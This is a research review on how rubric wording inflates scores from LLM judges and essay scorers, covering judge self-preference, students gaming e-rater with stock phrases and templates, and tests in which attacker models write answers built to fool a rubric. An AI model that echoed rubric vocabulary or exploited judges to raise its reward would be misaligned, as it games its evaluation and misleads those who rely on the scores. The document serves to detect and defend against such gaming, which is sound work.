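In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for tasks such as summarization and dialogue and then apply them. They conclude that models apply their own rubrics consistently but agree less with one another and with people. Their figures suggest that authorship mattered little for consistency. Averaged over all models and datasets, scores given with and without example ratings agreed about 69% of the time for the models' own rubrics and 71% for human-written ones. This comparison is rough because the models could choose their own rating scales. It also does not show whether a judge is more lenient when the response, too, comes from its own model family.

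### Self-preference when a program can check the answer

Judges can favour their own responses for reasons unrelated to the rubric's wording. Pombal and colleagues tested this self-preference with twelve models, each serving as both writer and judge. Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval gives instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench gives programming problems with tests that the code must pass. If the program shows that a judge's own response failed, the judge's preference for it cannot be legitimate.

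For each judge, the researchers looked only at criteria that a response had failed and counted how often the judge marked them as met. They then calculated

self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own responses ÷ average error rate on responses from other model families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. The results were more extreme on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5's ratio was 20.15 and GPT-OSS-120B's was 5.97. GPT-5 was correct on 97% of its verdicts there, so its ratio compares error rates that were probably small in absolute terms. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may also misunderstand it again as the judge.

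Results on HealthBench were mixed. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so it was harder on its own responses than on those of unrelated models. HealthBench has no program to supply the right answers, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges. They note that this tends to understate self-preference, because the five judges come from the same families as the models under test. The bias still changed some models' scores by up to 10 points.

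The researchers varied who had written the response, not how much of the rubric's vocabulary it contained, and they link self-preference to a judge's ability to recognize its own output. Shared wording is also unlikely to be the main cause of the results. A rule against commas or a test for a program offers almost no vocabulary to echo, and physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so none of the models had written that rubric.

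The results for negative criteria support the same conclusion. Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria that deduct points for a fault. A judge that gave credit for words shared with the criterion would be more likely to say that a response had the fault, which would lower the response's score. A judge that favours itself would instead overlook the fault.

Self-preference can therefore look like overlap inflation when one model family writes the rubric, answers the questions and grades the answers. A judge from an unrelated family would remove most of the self-preference but leave the shared wording. With such a judge, two families could each write a rubric and a set of responses for the same tasks. If shared wording or priorities raised the scores, each family's responses should do relatively better under its own rubric. Rewriting both rubrics in neutral language would help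 show how much of that advantage came from the wording.

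## Evidence from the marking of student writing

Students were trying to raise automated scores long before developers trained models on such scores. They often have more information about the marking than a policy has, because they can study the rubric as well as the question. They also have strong reasons to use it. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* that an English test can affect a person's access to work, education and residency, and that candidates know software scores many of these tests.

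Early essay-scoring engines measured features that tend to accompany good writing, rather than meaning, so students could aim for those features. E-rater, built by the testing company ETS, used cue words and sentence structures to find where an argument began. A later version measured vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein discuss the objection that such proxies are not what really matters in an essay. They reply that an engine's ability to give specific feedback is evidence that the gap between the proxies and what matters is closing. That reply is weak, since an engine can give specific feedback about a proxy.

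In testing research, a test's construct is the skill it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from anything else. *A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* includes differences in how severely raters judge as a source of this variance. Overlap inflation adds to it when some candidates echo the rubric more than others.

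However, credit for vocabulary is sometimes relevant. A physiology exam may reasonably require the name of a process, and a language test may reward a wide vocabulary. Whether a higher score counts as inflation depends on what the test is for.

### Fooling e-rater

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited experts to fool the e-rater scoring engine in *Stumping E-Rater*, a study described in an annotated bibliography from NCTE, the US association of English teachers. Writing specialists, linguists, and experts in testing and software wrote essays that they thought e-rater would score higher or lower than the essays deserved. Human readers scored the same essays and usually agreed with one another to within one point, so their marks were a fairly stable standard for judging e-rater's errors.

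According to Walsh and Ivan, this work showed that repeating sentences or whole paragraphs could raise a score. Phrases such as "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis" also had an outsized effect. These phrases suggest a balanced argument, which a rubric might well reward, but they fit any topic and need not appear in the rubric. The result is therefore similar to overlap inflation but not a direct case of it. The experts wrote whole essays for the study, so a comparison with human marks can show that e-rater scored an essay wrongly, but not how many points a single phrase added.

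Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not evaluate essays accurately if it were the only marker in a high-stakes test. A later chapter, *Stumping e-rater* (2014), reports that newer versions flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters.

Altering an existing answer gives a better measure of the effect. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) addressed this problem and found that scoring systems for short answers were vulnerable to repeated answers and to added words, taken either from the question's subject or from general academic vocabulary. A later ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming Behavior* (2019), describes a similar method of scoring a set of responses and then transforming each one to find out how susceptible the engine is. The insertion experiments on search passages use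 the same approach.

### Shell language and memorised templates

Isaac Bejar and other testing researchers use the term shell language for prepared phrases that have no content of their own. Using it is one of the tactics that Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) call construct-irrelevant response strategies in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*.

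The modern form is the template, a memorised essay with gaps for the topic. Samant and colleagues reproduce one from the internet that includes the sentence "There are a number of arguments in favour of my stance". A candidate can use it for almost any question, which helps when a test draws on too many questions for anyone to memorise an answer to each.

Samant and colleagues built a template detector for the Pearson Test of English. It compares a response with known templates and with the question, and counts the words that match neither as the candidate's own. On 106 test responses, it flagged 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and none of the others. Their work shows that candidates use shell language, but they did not measure how many points a template adds.

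Human raters also found templates hard to judge. At first they often gave the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and they recognised a template only after reading nearly the same words several times. Raters labelled each of 4,000 responses twice as templated or not, and the two labels differed for 910 (Cohen's kappa 0.446). An LLM judge that grades each response in a separate call is always like a rater seeing a template for the first time, unless its prompt includes examples.

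### The right words in the wrong order

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested whether scorers of short answers needed more than the right words. They used ten school questions, one of which asked how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons. Their fake answers were correct answers with the words shuffled, lists of nouns on the subject, or sequences of words or letters taken from either real answers or a general collection of English.

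Two scorers trained on marked student answers gave marks to many fake answers that should have scored zero. One, which relied on answer length and short sequences of letters and words, rejected only about 77% of the fake answers. The other, a neural network, rejected only about 53%, even though it agreed better with human marks on real answers.

Both scorers accepted more fake answers when these used material from real answers to the question. The simpler scorer did worst on shuffled answers, which kept every word of a correct answer. In the most extreme case, it gave full marks to the string in the paper's title, apparently because letter pairs such as "kg" were common in correct answers.

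Shuffling the words of an answer nearly isolates the effect of vocabulary, though some meaning may survive. Most people could work out the intended claim from "bamboo Pandas eat like to", and a lenient teacher might give it a point. Ding and colleagues say that people easily recognise randomly generated answers, but they did not ask human markers to score any.

These scorers also learned from marked answers and never read a rubric. They gave credit for the vocabulary of good answers, which probably overlaps with a rubric's vocabulary but is not identical to it. The best remedy was training the simpler scorer on shuffled answers labelled as wrong, which only slightly reduced its accuracy on real answers. Removing letter sequences and single words from its features also blocked most fakes, but made it more likely to reject correct answers with spelling mistakes.

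### Language models as markers

The system that Walsh and Ivan tested is much harder to fool. They added sentences to the 545 answers, repeated whole answers, introduced spelling errors, reworded the text and paired answers with the wrong questions. The original answers averaged 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Change to the answers | Mean score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
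| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Reworded in the simplest style | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Reworded in the most complex style | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repeating an answer lowered its score slightly. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with work by Ravindran and Choi, in which repetition raised the scores given by an older kind of language model by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

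The spelling result suggests that the models did not base their scores on exact word matching. With 30% of characters altered, a six-letter word has only about a 12% chance of staying intact, yet the average score barely fell. The models could probably still recognise many damaged words, so they may have given credit for vocabulary in a looser sense.

Rewording answers is a better test of whether sophisticated wording raises scores. One answer to a question about collaboration scored 4.6, and so did a simpler version that replaced "collaboration" with "work together" and dropped other formal words. Across all the answers, though, the most complex versions scored 0.33 points higher than the simplest. Sophisticated wording may have raised scores slightly, or the simplest versions, which were also shorter, may have lost some content.

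The results for mismatched answers are more ambiguous. An answer to the wrong question scored 0.69 points higher if the two questions tested the same skill. Walsh and Ivan think this shows the system working as intended, since such an answer can still show collaborative behaviour. But an answer about collaboration also uses the vocabulary of collaboration, and the experiment can't separate the effects of behaviour and vocabulary on the score.

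Their evidence covers one test and one system, which extracts features before it scores. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Nobody re-marked the altered answers by hand, so the results don't show whether the same changes would have affected human markers' scores.

A single model that grades directly may be less robust. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B grade students' answers to science questions, using a reference answer and grading guidelines. Paraphrasing a student's answer hardly affected the model's agreement with human marks, and sometimes improved it slightly. Replacing words with synonyms reduced agreement more than any other change they tried, including typing errors.

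The synonym result is only weak evidence that the model depended on particular words, because an automatic tool chose the synonyms and some replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar. The human marks were for the original answers, so the model may have been right to reject some of the altered ones. The paraphrases also changed the wording but did no harm, which is evidence against a strong dependence on exact words.

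Deng and colleagues also replaced students' answers with fixed texts, such as "I don't know" or a claim that the answer was high quality. The model rejected more than 90% of these. It was more lenient with genuine answers that missed the point, and often called irrelevant ones partially correct. This is consistent with the model checking whether answers are on topic, but Deng and colleagues did not measure how many words those answers shared with the reference or the guidelines.

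### When human markers reward the same features

Human marks are an imperfect check on LLM judges. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) reports that human marks on legal exams rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. The link with jargon may be partly deserved, because students who know more law probably use more legal terms. If some of it is undeserved, an LLM judge could also over-reward jargon, and its agreement with human marks could hide the error, as it could in relevance labelling.

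Nagl describes a study of four US law exams in which GPT-5's scores correlated with the professor's grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when the model had the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 without it. A rubric written for the exam helped, but these correlations can't show whether the model and the professors were both giving credit for jargon.

In a Polish study that Nagl covers, an LLM judge and human examiners disagreed sharply about three judgments that a language model wrote for a professional legal exam. The LLM judge, which had the examiners' criteria and the correct analysis, gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. One possible explanation is that the judgments contained much of the expected legal language. Another is that the criteria lacked a rule that one serious error should outweigh everything else. The study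 didn't vary the wording of the criteria, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Spelling errors may sway human markers more than automated ones. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which human raters scored texts with spelling errors very differently from texts without them, whereas Walsh and Ivan's own system tolerated many errors. The comparison is loose because the tests were different, but it does not support the idea that a human marker is always the safer choice.

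Human readers can also favour model-written essays when they mark with a rubric. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed Korean argumentative essays that three university students had marked with a 100-point rubric. The 24 model-written essays averaged 71.79 and the six by school students averaged 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points. Spelling and a suitable level of formality accounted for 8.19 points of the gap. The school students' essays did better on natural Korean phrasing and creative content, although agreement between the readers on those criteria was poor.

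This is weak evidence about rubric wording. No LLM judge took part, nobody altered an essay, and the essays came from an existing dataset, so the models that wrote some of them had almost certainly never seen the rubric. The readers had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models, and they guessed each essay's source while marking it. The gap may reflect both the rubric's weighting, which gave expression half the points, and real differences in quality.

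### From candidates to models

After Pearson released its first template detector, the detection rate steadily declined, rose when the company updated the detector, and then fell again. Test takers were learning from forums and influencers which templates no longer worked. A model trained on rubric scores could adapt similarly, so a list of forbidden phrases may soon be out of date.

Samant and colleagues also noticed that online advice had improved. It had begun to tell candidates to write about the actual question and put more than single words in the gaps. Once the easy method worked less well, more of the advice concerned the skill itself.

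The results from the older engines can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in language models. E-rater and the scorers that Ding and colleagues tested did not use a rubric, and a modern language model is unlikely to share the fault of accepting random letters. As with relevance labelling, the main lesson is that a scorer can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still fail on unusual ones.

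Testing companies can also send suspicious answers to a human marker, while a developer who scores hundreds of thousands of responses during training can check only a small sample by hand.

Borrowed phrases also need to be judged differently in student writing and model output. A language test is supposed to measure what the candidate can write, so a memorised sentence misrepresents that ability even when it fits the question perfectly. A chatbot's user has little reason to care whether a sentence is original, so judges of model output need only check whether the borrowed words do what the rubric asks.

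## How to test a judge prompt for credit given to wording

None of the researchers discussed so far varied how much an answer's wording overlaps with its rubric's while keeping everything else fixed. A developer can do this with about 130 tasks and some careful editing. In one experiment, the developer adds the rubric's words to answers with and without substance. In another, the developer writes both the rubric and the answers in two wordings.

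In both experiments, use the exact judge prompt, model version and settings you will use in practice. Grade each answer in a separate call so that the judge can't compare versions. Before scoring, decide how large an effect would matter.

### Measuring overlap

Measure overlap before grading anything, because an edit that should remove the rubric's words can leave some behind. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) has a simple recipe, which it uses to compare questionnaires. Put the text in lower case, split it into words, drop common words such as "the", and strip endings such as "-ing" and the plural "-s". Check that the software also matches "acknowledges" with "acknowledged". Then calculate one or both of these:

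share of rubric words found = |R ∩ A| ÷ |R|

Jaccard index = |R ∩ A| ÷ |R ∪ A|

R is the set of content words in the rubric and A is the set in the answer. The first formula is rubric overlap as defined earlier. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

The earlier criterion, "acknowledges the limits of the evidence and weighs alternative explanations", has six content words. The empty answer that only claims to have done both contains all six and three others, so the share is 1 and the Jaccard index is 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67. If the same sentence appeared in a long answer with 150 different content words, the share would still be 1, but the Jaccard index would fall to 6 ÷ 150 = 0.04.

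The share is therefore better for comparing a short criterion with a long answer, but it has the opposite weakness, since a long answer will contain more of the rubric's words by chance. Comparing versions of the same length avoids both problems.

Neither measure accounts for word order or repetition, a limit that *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) notes for the Jaccard index. Some judges in the insertion tests gave more credit for a phrase copied whole than for scattered words, so the longest copied phrase is worth recording too.

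Word counts also miss synonyms. *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches* (2026) points out that the Jaccard index treats "retail" and "shopping" as unrelated. Embedding similarity can help. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings on a scale from −1 to 1.

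These similarities are easy to misread because even loosely related texts can score well above zero. In *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on software for analysing questionnaires, every pair among 50 personality items had a similarity between 0.394 and 0.938. Items that measured the same trait in opposite directions still averaged about 0.58. An answer that contradicts a criterion may look much like one that meets it by this measure.

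Embeddings also respond to shared words. *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* (2026) compares instructions with the labels of the on-screen elements they refer to, and reports correlations of about 0.68 to 0.82 between embedding distance and Jaccard distance across five families of embedding model. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between embedding similarity and word overlap in successive descriptions of the same object. High scores on both measures are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence. The measures are more informative when they disagree. An answer with high embedding similarity but few of the rubric's words is probably on the right subject, so it helps test whether the judge checks only the topic.

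*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for reporting overlap in wording. The researchers used written descriptions of people to alter models' activations, then gave the models questionnaires about risk-taking and personality. Because the descriptions might have changed the models' answers simply by sharing wording with the questionnaires, the researchers compared every description with every questionnaire item, using both the Jaccard index and embedding similarity, and reported the mean and the maximum. They also calculated a ceiling from texts built out of the questionnaire items.

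| Text compared with the questionnaire | Highest Jaccard index | Highest embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk questionnaire: descriptions of risky behaviour | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Risk questionnaire: ceiling | 0.667 | 0.859 |
| Personality questionnaire: personality profiles | 0.400 | 0.717 |
| Personality questionnaire: ceiling | 0.400 | 0.718 |

A Jaccard index of 0.4 is high here because the ceiling is also 0.4. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that shared content is a serious objection in that case.

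They also warn that two texts can share a form even when their content overlaps little. Some of their descriptions began "Act as if you're someone who", which resembles the personality questionnaire's "I see myself as someone who", but a count of shared content words would mostly miss this. An answer can likewise copy a rubric's headings or the order of its criteria while using few of its words, so the test should compare headings and order separately.

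The results of a judge test should include the overlap with each criterion, as well as the mean and the maximum. A single copied criterion can explain a higher score even if the mean is low. But the maximum alone can mislead, because a rubric with many criteria has more chances of a high match.

### Four versions of each answer

A tester can separate credit for wording from credit for substance by writing responses that have both, only one, or neither. The next table shows examples for the criterion about the limits of the evidence. The scores are invented. They represent averages over many tasks on a five-point scale, not scores for the sentences shown.

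| Version | Example | Rubric words found | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | "After reading what researchers have published about the drug and thinking it over carefully, we can conclude that it works." | 0 of 6 | 1.4 |
| Words only | "Having acknowledged the limits of the evidence and weighed the alternative explanations, we can conclude that the drug works." | 6 of 6 | 2.3 |
| Substance only | "Only two small trials tested the drug, and patients who took it also slept more, which could account for the gain." | 0 of 6 | 3.9 |
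| Both | "We acknowledge the limits of the evidence, two small trials, and weigh an alternative explanation, that patients also slept more." | 6 of 6 | 4.2 |

The four means give two estimates of the effect of words and two of the effect of substance:

- Words add 2.3 − 1.4 = 0.9 points without substance and 4.2 − 3.9 = 0.3 points with it.
- Substance adds 3.9 − 1.4 = 2.5 points without the words and 4.2 − 2.3 = 1.9 points with them.

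This judge responds mainly to substance, but it also gives undeserved credit for words. Without the version that has neither, you can't tell whether the 2.3 comes from the words or is the score the judge gives any answer on the subject.

Of the two estimates for words, the 0.3 is more relevant when you compare two good systems, because both will usually supply some substance. The 0.9 may matter more when you train a model on the scores, since the model could learn to produce the empty version. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because an answer that already scores 3.9 has little room to rise. Repeating the test with answers of middling quality would help show whether it does.

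In the example, overlap rises from 0 to 1, so 0.9 and 0.3 are also estimates of k, the number of points that full overlap adds. Real answers usually contain some of the rubric's words already. If an edit raised overlap from 0.4 to 0.8, you would estimate k by dividing the change in score by the increase in overlap, 0.4.

The versions should differ in as little else as possible. The examples are each 19 to 21 words long, and both empty versions contain a claim of careful thought and end with the same conclusion. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, the study of Popperian coding instructions, the full instructions and the headings-only version differed in procedure and length as well as vocabulary, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of vocabulary. That would require changing only the vocabulary.

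To test the effect of vocabulary, Kocielnik and colleagues contrasted "I turned over 12 cards from the deck" with "I opened 12 boxes from the crate", which changes the nouns but not the number. This contrast had no detectable effect on the models' behaviour, but contrasts between large and small quantities did affect it. A similar control for a judge would be an empty answer that uses terms from another task's rubric. If it scored as high as the words-only version, the judge would probably be rewarding impressive vocabulary in general.

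### Two wordings of the rubric and the answer

The four versions can't show whether exact words matter, because the words-only answer also mentions the criterion's subject. To find out, write the rubric in two wordings with the same meaning, and write each answer in the vocabulary of each rubric. The second version of the criterion might be "notes weaknesses in the data and considers other readings of the result". Then grade both answers with both rubrics. These means are also invented:

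| | Answer in wording 1 | Answer in wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric in wording 1 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Rubric in wording 2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The overlap effect is the mean of the matched pairs minus the mean of the unmatched pairs:

(3.9 + 3.8) ÷ 2 − (3.5 + 3.6) ÷ 2 = 3.85 − 3.55 = 0.3

If wording 1 makes for better prose, that advantage adds equally to both means, because answers in wording 1 appear once among the matched pairs and once among the unmatched pairs. It therefore disappears when you subtract one mean from the other. A difference in strictness between the two rubrics cancels in the same way.

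With the first rubric alone, the matched answer would score 0.4 points higher than the unmatched one. That overstates the effect of matching, because answers in wording 1 score 0.1 points higher on average across the two rubrics. With the second rubric alone, the difference would be 0.2 points, which understates the effect.

This cancellation works only if the two rubrics mean the same thing. If "weaknesses in the data" is narrower than "limits of the evidence", an answer about faulty data may match the second rubric in substance as well as in words. Two people should check that any answer meeting one version of the criterion would also meet the other.

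*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for models that carry out research tasks, reports that agreement between judges and people fell by 15–20% when a language model rewrote the criteria. The rewriting added qualifiers and examples, so the loss may have come from the additions rather than the new wording. A test can avoid such additions by asking for substitutions of similar length, and it can use several rewritten versions so that the result doesn't depend on one set of synonyms.

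Even a careful paraphrase of a rubric can change a judge's scores. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared scores under original rubrics with scores under paraphrases that had the same meaning. For the most stable of the six rubric sources they tested, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.70. The crossed design separates this instability from credit for overlap.

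An overlap effect of 0.3 could mean that the judge scores matched answers too high, or that it scores unmatched ones too low because it fails to recognise a point in different words. Running the crossed test on empty answers as well helps to tell these apart. An empty answer deserves no credit under either wording, so any rise when the words match is undeserved. If empty answers score well above the neither version but matching makes no difference, the judge is probably checking the topic.

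A simpler first check for judges that use a reference answer is to compare their scores for exact copies and paraphrases of it. Gulaya (2026) did this with seven judges in *Beyond Recall*, a study of AI personalization. Both versions deserved about 5 out of 5. Four judges gave both 5.00, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the copies 4.15 and the paraphrases 3.55. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the paraphrases lower by 0.25 and 0.30. This check measures credit for a reference answer's wording, not a rubric's. A judge that gives both versions 5.00 may still have a preference that the 5-point cap hides.

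### How many answers to grade

Suppose you want to detect a difference of 0.2 points between two versions of an answer. For a paired comparison, the approximate number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ difference)²

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size. If the SD is 0.8,

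n = 7.84 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 125.4

so you need about 126 pairs. Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number. A pilot with 20 or 30 tasks should give a rough estimate of the SD.

Each pair should come from a different task, since answers to the same task share a rubric and are not independent. Grading an answer several times and averaging the scores reduces noise, but it doesn't give you more pairs.

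Testing whether words have a different effect with and without substance takes more tasks, because it compares two differences, each with its own noise. If the two differences are independent and each has an SD of 0.8, you need about 251 tasks to detect a gap of 0.2 between them. You need only about 28 to detect a gap of 0.6, as in the invented example.

A confidence interval is worth reporting even if the result is not significant. With 126 pairs and an SD of 0.8, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 points on either side of the estimate. A measured effect of zero would rule out a large effect but not one of 0.1, which could reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems.

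### Keeping quality and length fixed

The test is valid only if adding the rubric's words makes an answer neither better nor worse, and the words-only version has really lost its substance. To check this, at least two raters should list the facts and actions in each version and say which version they would prefer to receive. They should not know which version is which, or see the rubric, because seeing it might lead them to reward its words too.

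Finding no difference in a small sample of ratings is weak evidence that the two versions are equally good. Testers can choose a margin in advance, such as 0.1 points, and accept the edits only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. If raters prefer the version with the rubric's words, perhaps because the terms make the answer clearer, some of the judge's extra credit is deserved.

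Some tasks allow a firmer check. With code, you can change only the comments and explanation, then run the same tests on both versions. With a mathematics problem, a program can confirm that both versions have the same final answer. These checks do not cover clarity, so it is still worth having people read a sample.

Length needs a separate test because judges can reward or penalise it. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* cites an experiment by Wu and Aji in which longer answers with minor factual errors scored higher than shorter correct ones. Gulaya found a correlation of 0.60 between length and score when the answering model had no background information, and almost none when it did. But when Gulaya added generic padding to correct answers, GPT-4o's score fell from 5.00 to 3.35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 4.15 to 1.20.

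Appending a sentence full of rubric terms is therefore risky, because a penalty for padding could cancel out the credit for the terms and make a vulnerable judge look safe. It is better to replace existing words and keep the length about the same. A tester who has to add a sentence can add a neutral one of equal length to the comparison version. In Walsh and Ivan's test, the sentence naming the competency made answers 14% longer without changing their scores. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the comparison answers would have shown whether a length penalty was cancelling out credit for the competency's name.

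### Why agreement with people is not enough

Rare errors barely lower a judge's agreement with human markers. Suppose 3% of the answers in a validation set use the rubric's words without the substance. A judge that passes all of them and makes no other errors would agree with accurate human markers 97% of the time. If a model learned to write such answers, the judge would be wrong much more often.

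Agreement among judges has the same limitation. In Roy and colleagues' comparison, the rubrics with the highest agreement between judges were not the ones that best resisted answers designed to exploit them. When the researchers edited rubrics to make them harder to exploit, successful exploits fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519.

### Answers written only to pass the rubric

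The controlled tests use edits that you thought of in advance. To look for other weaknesses, ask a strong model to write answers that score well but do not do what the criteria intend. Roy and colleagues did this with three separate roles. An attacker model sees a criterion and writes a response meant to score highly while violating its intent. The judge scores the response. A verifier, which knows neither the attacker's strategy nor the score, then decides whether the response really meets the criterion. The verified fool rate is

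(attempts that score above a chosen threshold and that the verifier confirms as exploits) ÷ (all attempts)

If 60 of 100 attempts pass the threshold and the verifier confirms 40 of those as exploits, the rate is 40%. The verifier is important because some attempts will be good answers. The rate also depends on the attacker's skill, so a comparison of two rubrics should use the same attacker. The verifier is a language model too and may have the same blind spots as the judge, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

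A high rate of successful exploits is not by itself evidence of overlap inflation, because the exploits might succeed by inventing facts or adding padding. Testers can check whether wording is responsible by measuring the overlap in the successful attempts, replacing the rubric's words in those attempts with synonyms, and grading the attempts again.

An example in *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why these answers need careful reading. A question asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, and the rubric gives credit for listing them all. The sample passing answer, as printed, covers Apple and Amazon and then says that it gives a company-by-company overview. Fu and colleagues criticize the rubric for rewarding superficial completeness when the request isn't feasible. The criticism is fair, but an answer with two companies also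 fails the criterion as written, so a judge that passed it would be wrong too.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses two related tests to find gaps in a rubric. One asks a model for a bad answer whose faults the rubric might not cover. The other asks for an answer that meets every criterion. Each time, a separate reviewer sees only the task and the answer, and lists what is wrong or missing. Hiding the rubric is sensible, because a reviewer who had it might miss the same faults. These tests are better at finding missing criteria than at detecting credit given to wording.

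Tkachenko and colleagues also compare how often answers from a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion, and remove criteria that clearly favour the weaker one. This could miss a criterion that rewards vocabulary, since a stronger model may also use more of the expected terms. The four-version test allows a more direct comparison, by subtracting the pass rate of words-only answers from the pass rate of substance-only answers for each criterion. If 90% of substance-only answers and 85% of words-only answers pass a criterion, it hardly separates them and needs attention first.

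A revised rubric needs to be tested again with new answers, because the old ones may exploit only the loophole that the revision closed. The test should also include correct answers in unfamiliar wording, since a rubric could otherwise pass simply by rejecting more answers of every kind. *RubricArmor* includes a similar check that a revised rubric still accepts other correct solutions.

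## How to write rubrics and judge prompts that credit substance

A rubric writer can reduce overlap inflation by making criteria harder to meet just by using the right words. A developer can also change how the judge reads a response, or how a program combines the judge's verdicts. Researchers have tested many such changes, but nearly always to see whether they reduce general judge error, such as disagreement with human markers. The closest test to one of overlap inflation measured how much a reward rose when a medical answer named a checklist item without discussing it. The case for most of these practices therefore rests on reasoning about how they work, plus some evidence that they do no harm.

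### Criteria that require a result

Some rubrics explicitly reward particular wording. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires each of two names for the injury to appear at least twice. A better judge would give the same inflated score, because the fault is in the rubric. "Ligament laxity" is useful only as a sign that the response explains why young children are at risk, so the criterion should require that explanation, in any words.

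The Rubricon pipeline, by Tkachenko and colleagues, checks for criteria that a weak, evasive response could pass and a strong one might fail. A language model looks for three faults and proposes a rewrite for each criterion it flags.

| Fault | Example | Proposed rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids something instead of requiring something | "Does not fabricate data" | Uses the values given in the task to compute the result |
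| Rewards hedging | "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" | States the assumed value and applies it consistently |
| Rewards declaring a method | "Provides explicit formulas or step-by-step procedures" | Computes a named result with a named method and reports a value in the expected range |

The third fault is the most relevant to overlap inflation, because a response can claim to use a method by repeating its name from the rubric. The advice on hedging is more doubtful, because when the task lacks the data for an answer, saying so may be the best response. A criterion that requires a number would then reward an invented one. Another Rubricon prompt addresses this by letting a criterion require a number, name or quotation only if it can come from the task, ordinary reasoning or common knowledge.

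The evidence for the check is modest. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked responses with their rubrics and with rubrics written by experts, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Pruning raised the average rank correlation from 0.395 to 0.408 and cut the average rubric from 31.0 criteria to 26.7. But pruning also removed criteria that a weaker model met more often than a stronger one, so the check may not account for all of the improvement. The pipeline deletes flagged criteria rather than rewriting them, so the result doesn't show that the rewrites work, and it doesn't measure overlap either.

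The check takes one model call per rubric, but the full pipeline requires about 2,500 verdicts per task before it adds or prunes anything. It drafts five rubrics of about 21 criteria for each task and grades eight sample responses three times on every criterion.

### One criterion rewritten

The criterion "acknowledges the limits of the evidence and weighs alternative explanations" has two of the weaknesses described above. It asks for an acknowledgement, which a response can supply by claiming to have made one, and it names no facts. For the question about whether a drug improves memory, it could become two criteria:

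1. "States a specific weakness of the trials, for example that there were only two or that they were small. The weakness must match the trial summaries supplied with the task. Saying that the evidence has limits, or that the response has considered them, earns nothing."
2. "Gives a specific cause other than the drug that could explain the improvement in memory, for example that the patients also slept more. Saying that there are alternative explanations, without giving one, earns nothing."

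The empty response, with its claim to have "acknowledged the limits of the evidence", now fails both criteria. The response that mentioned two small trials and extra sleep passes both. It would fail a stricter version that also required an explanation of how the weakness affects the conclusion, because it doesn't explain why small trials matter. The stricter version may be a better standard, but it would also lower the scores of some good answers, so a drop in scores after such a rewrite would not come entirely from removing inflation.

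The reference to the trial summaries stops a response from earning credit with an invented weakness, but only if the judge can read the summaries. Rubricon's judge sees only one response and one criterion, so the criterion itself would have to contain the facts. A complete list of acceptable weaknesses would make grading easier, but would lead the judge to reject a correct answer that the writer had not thought of.

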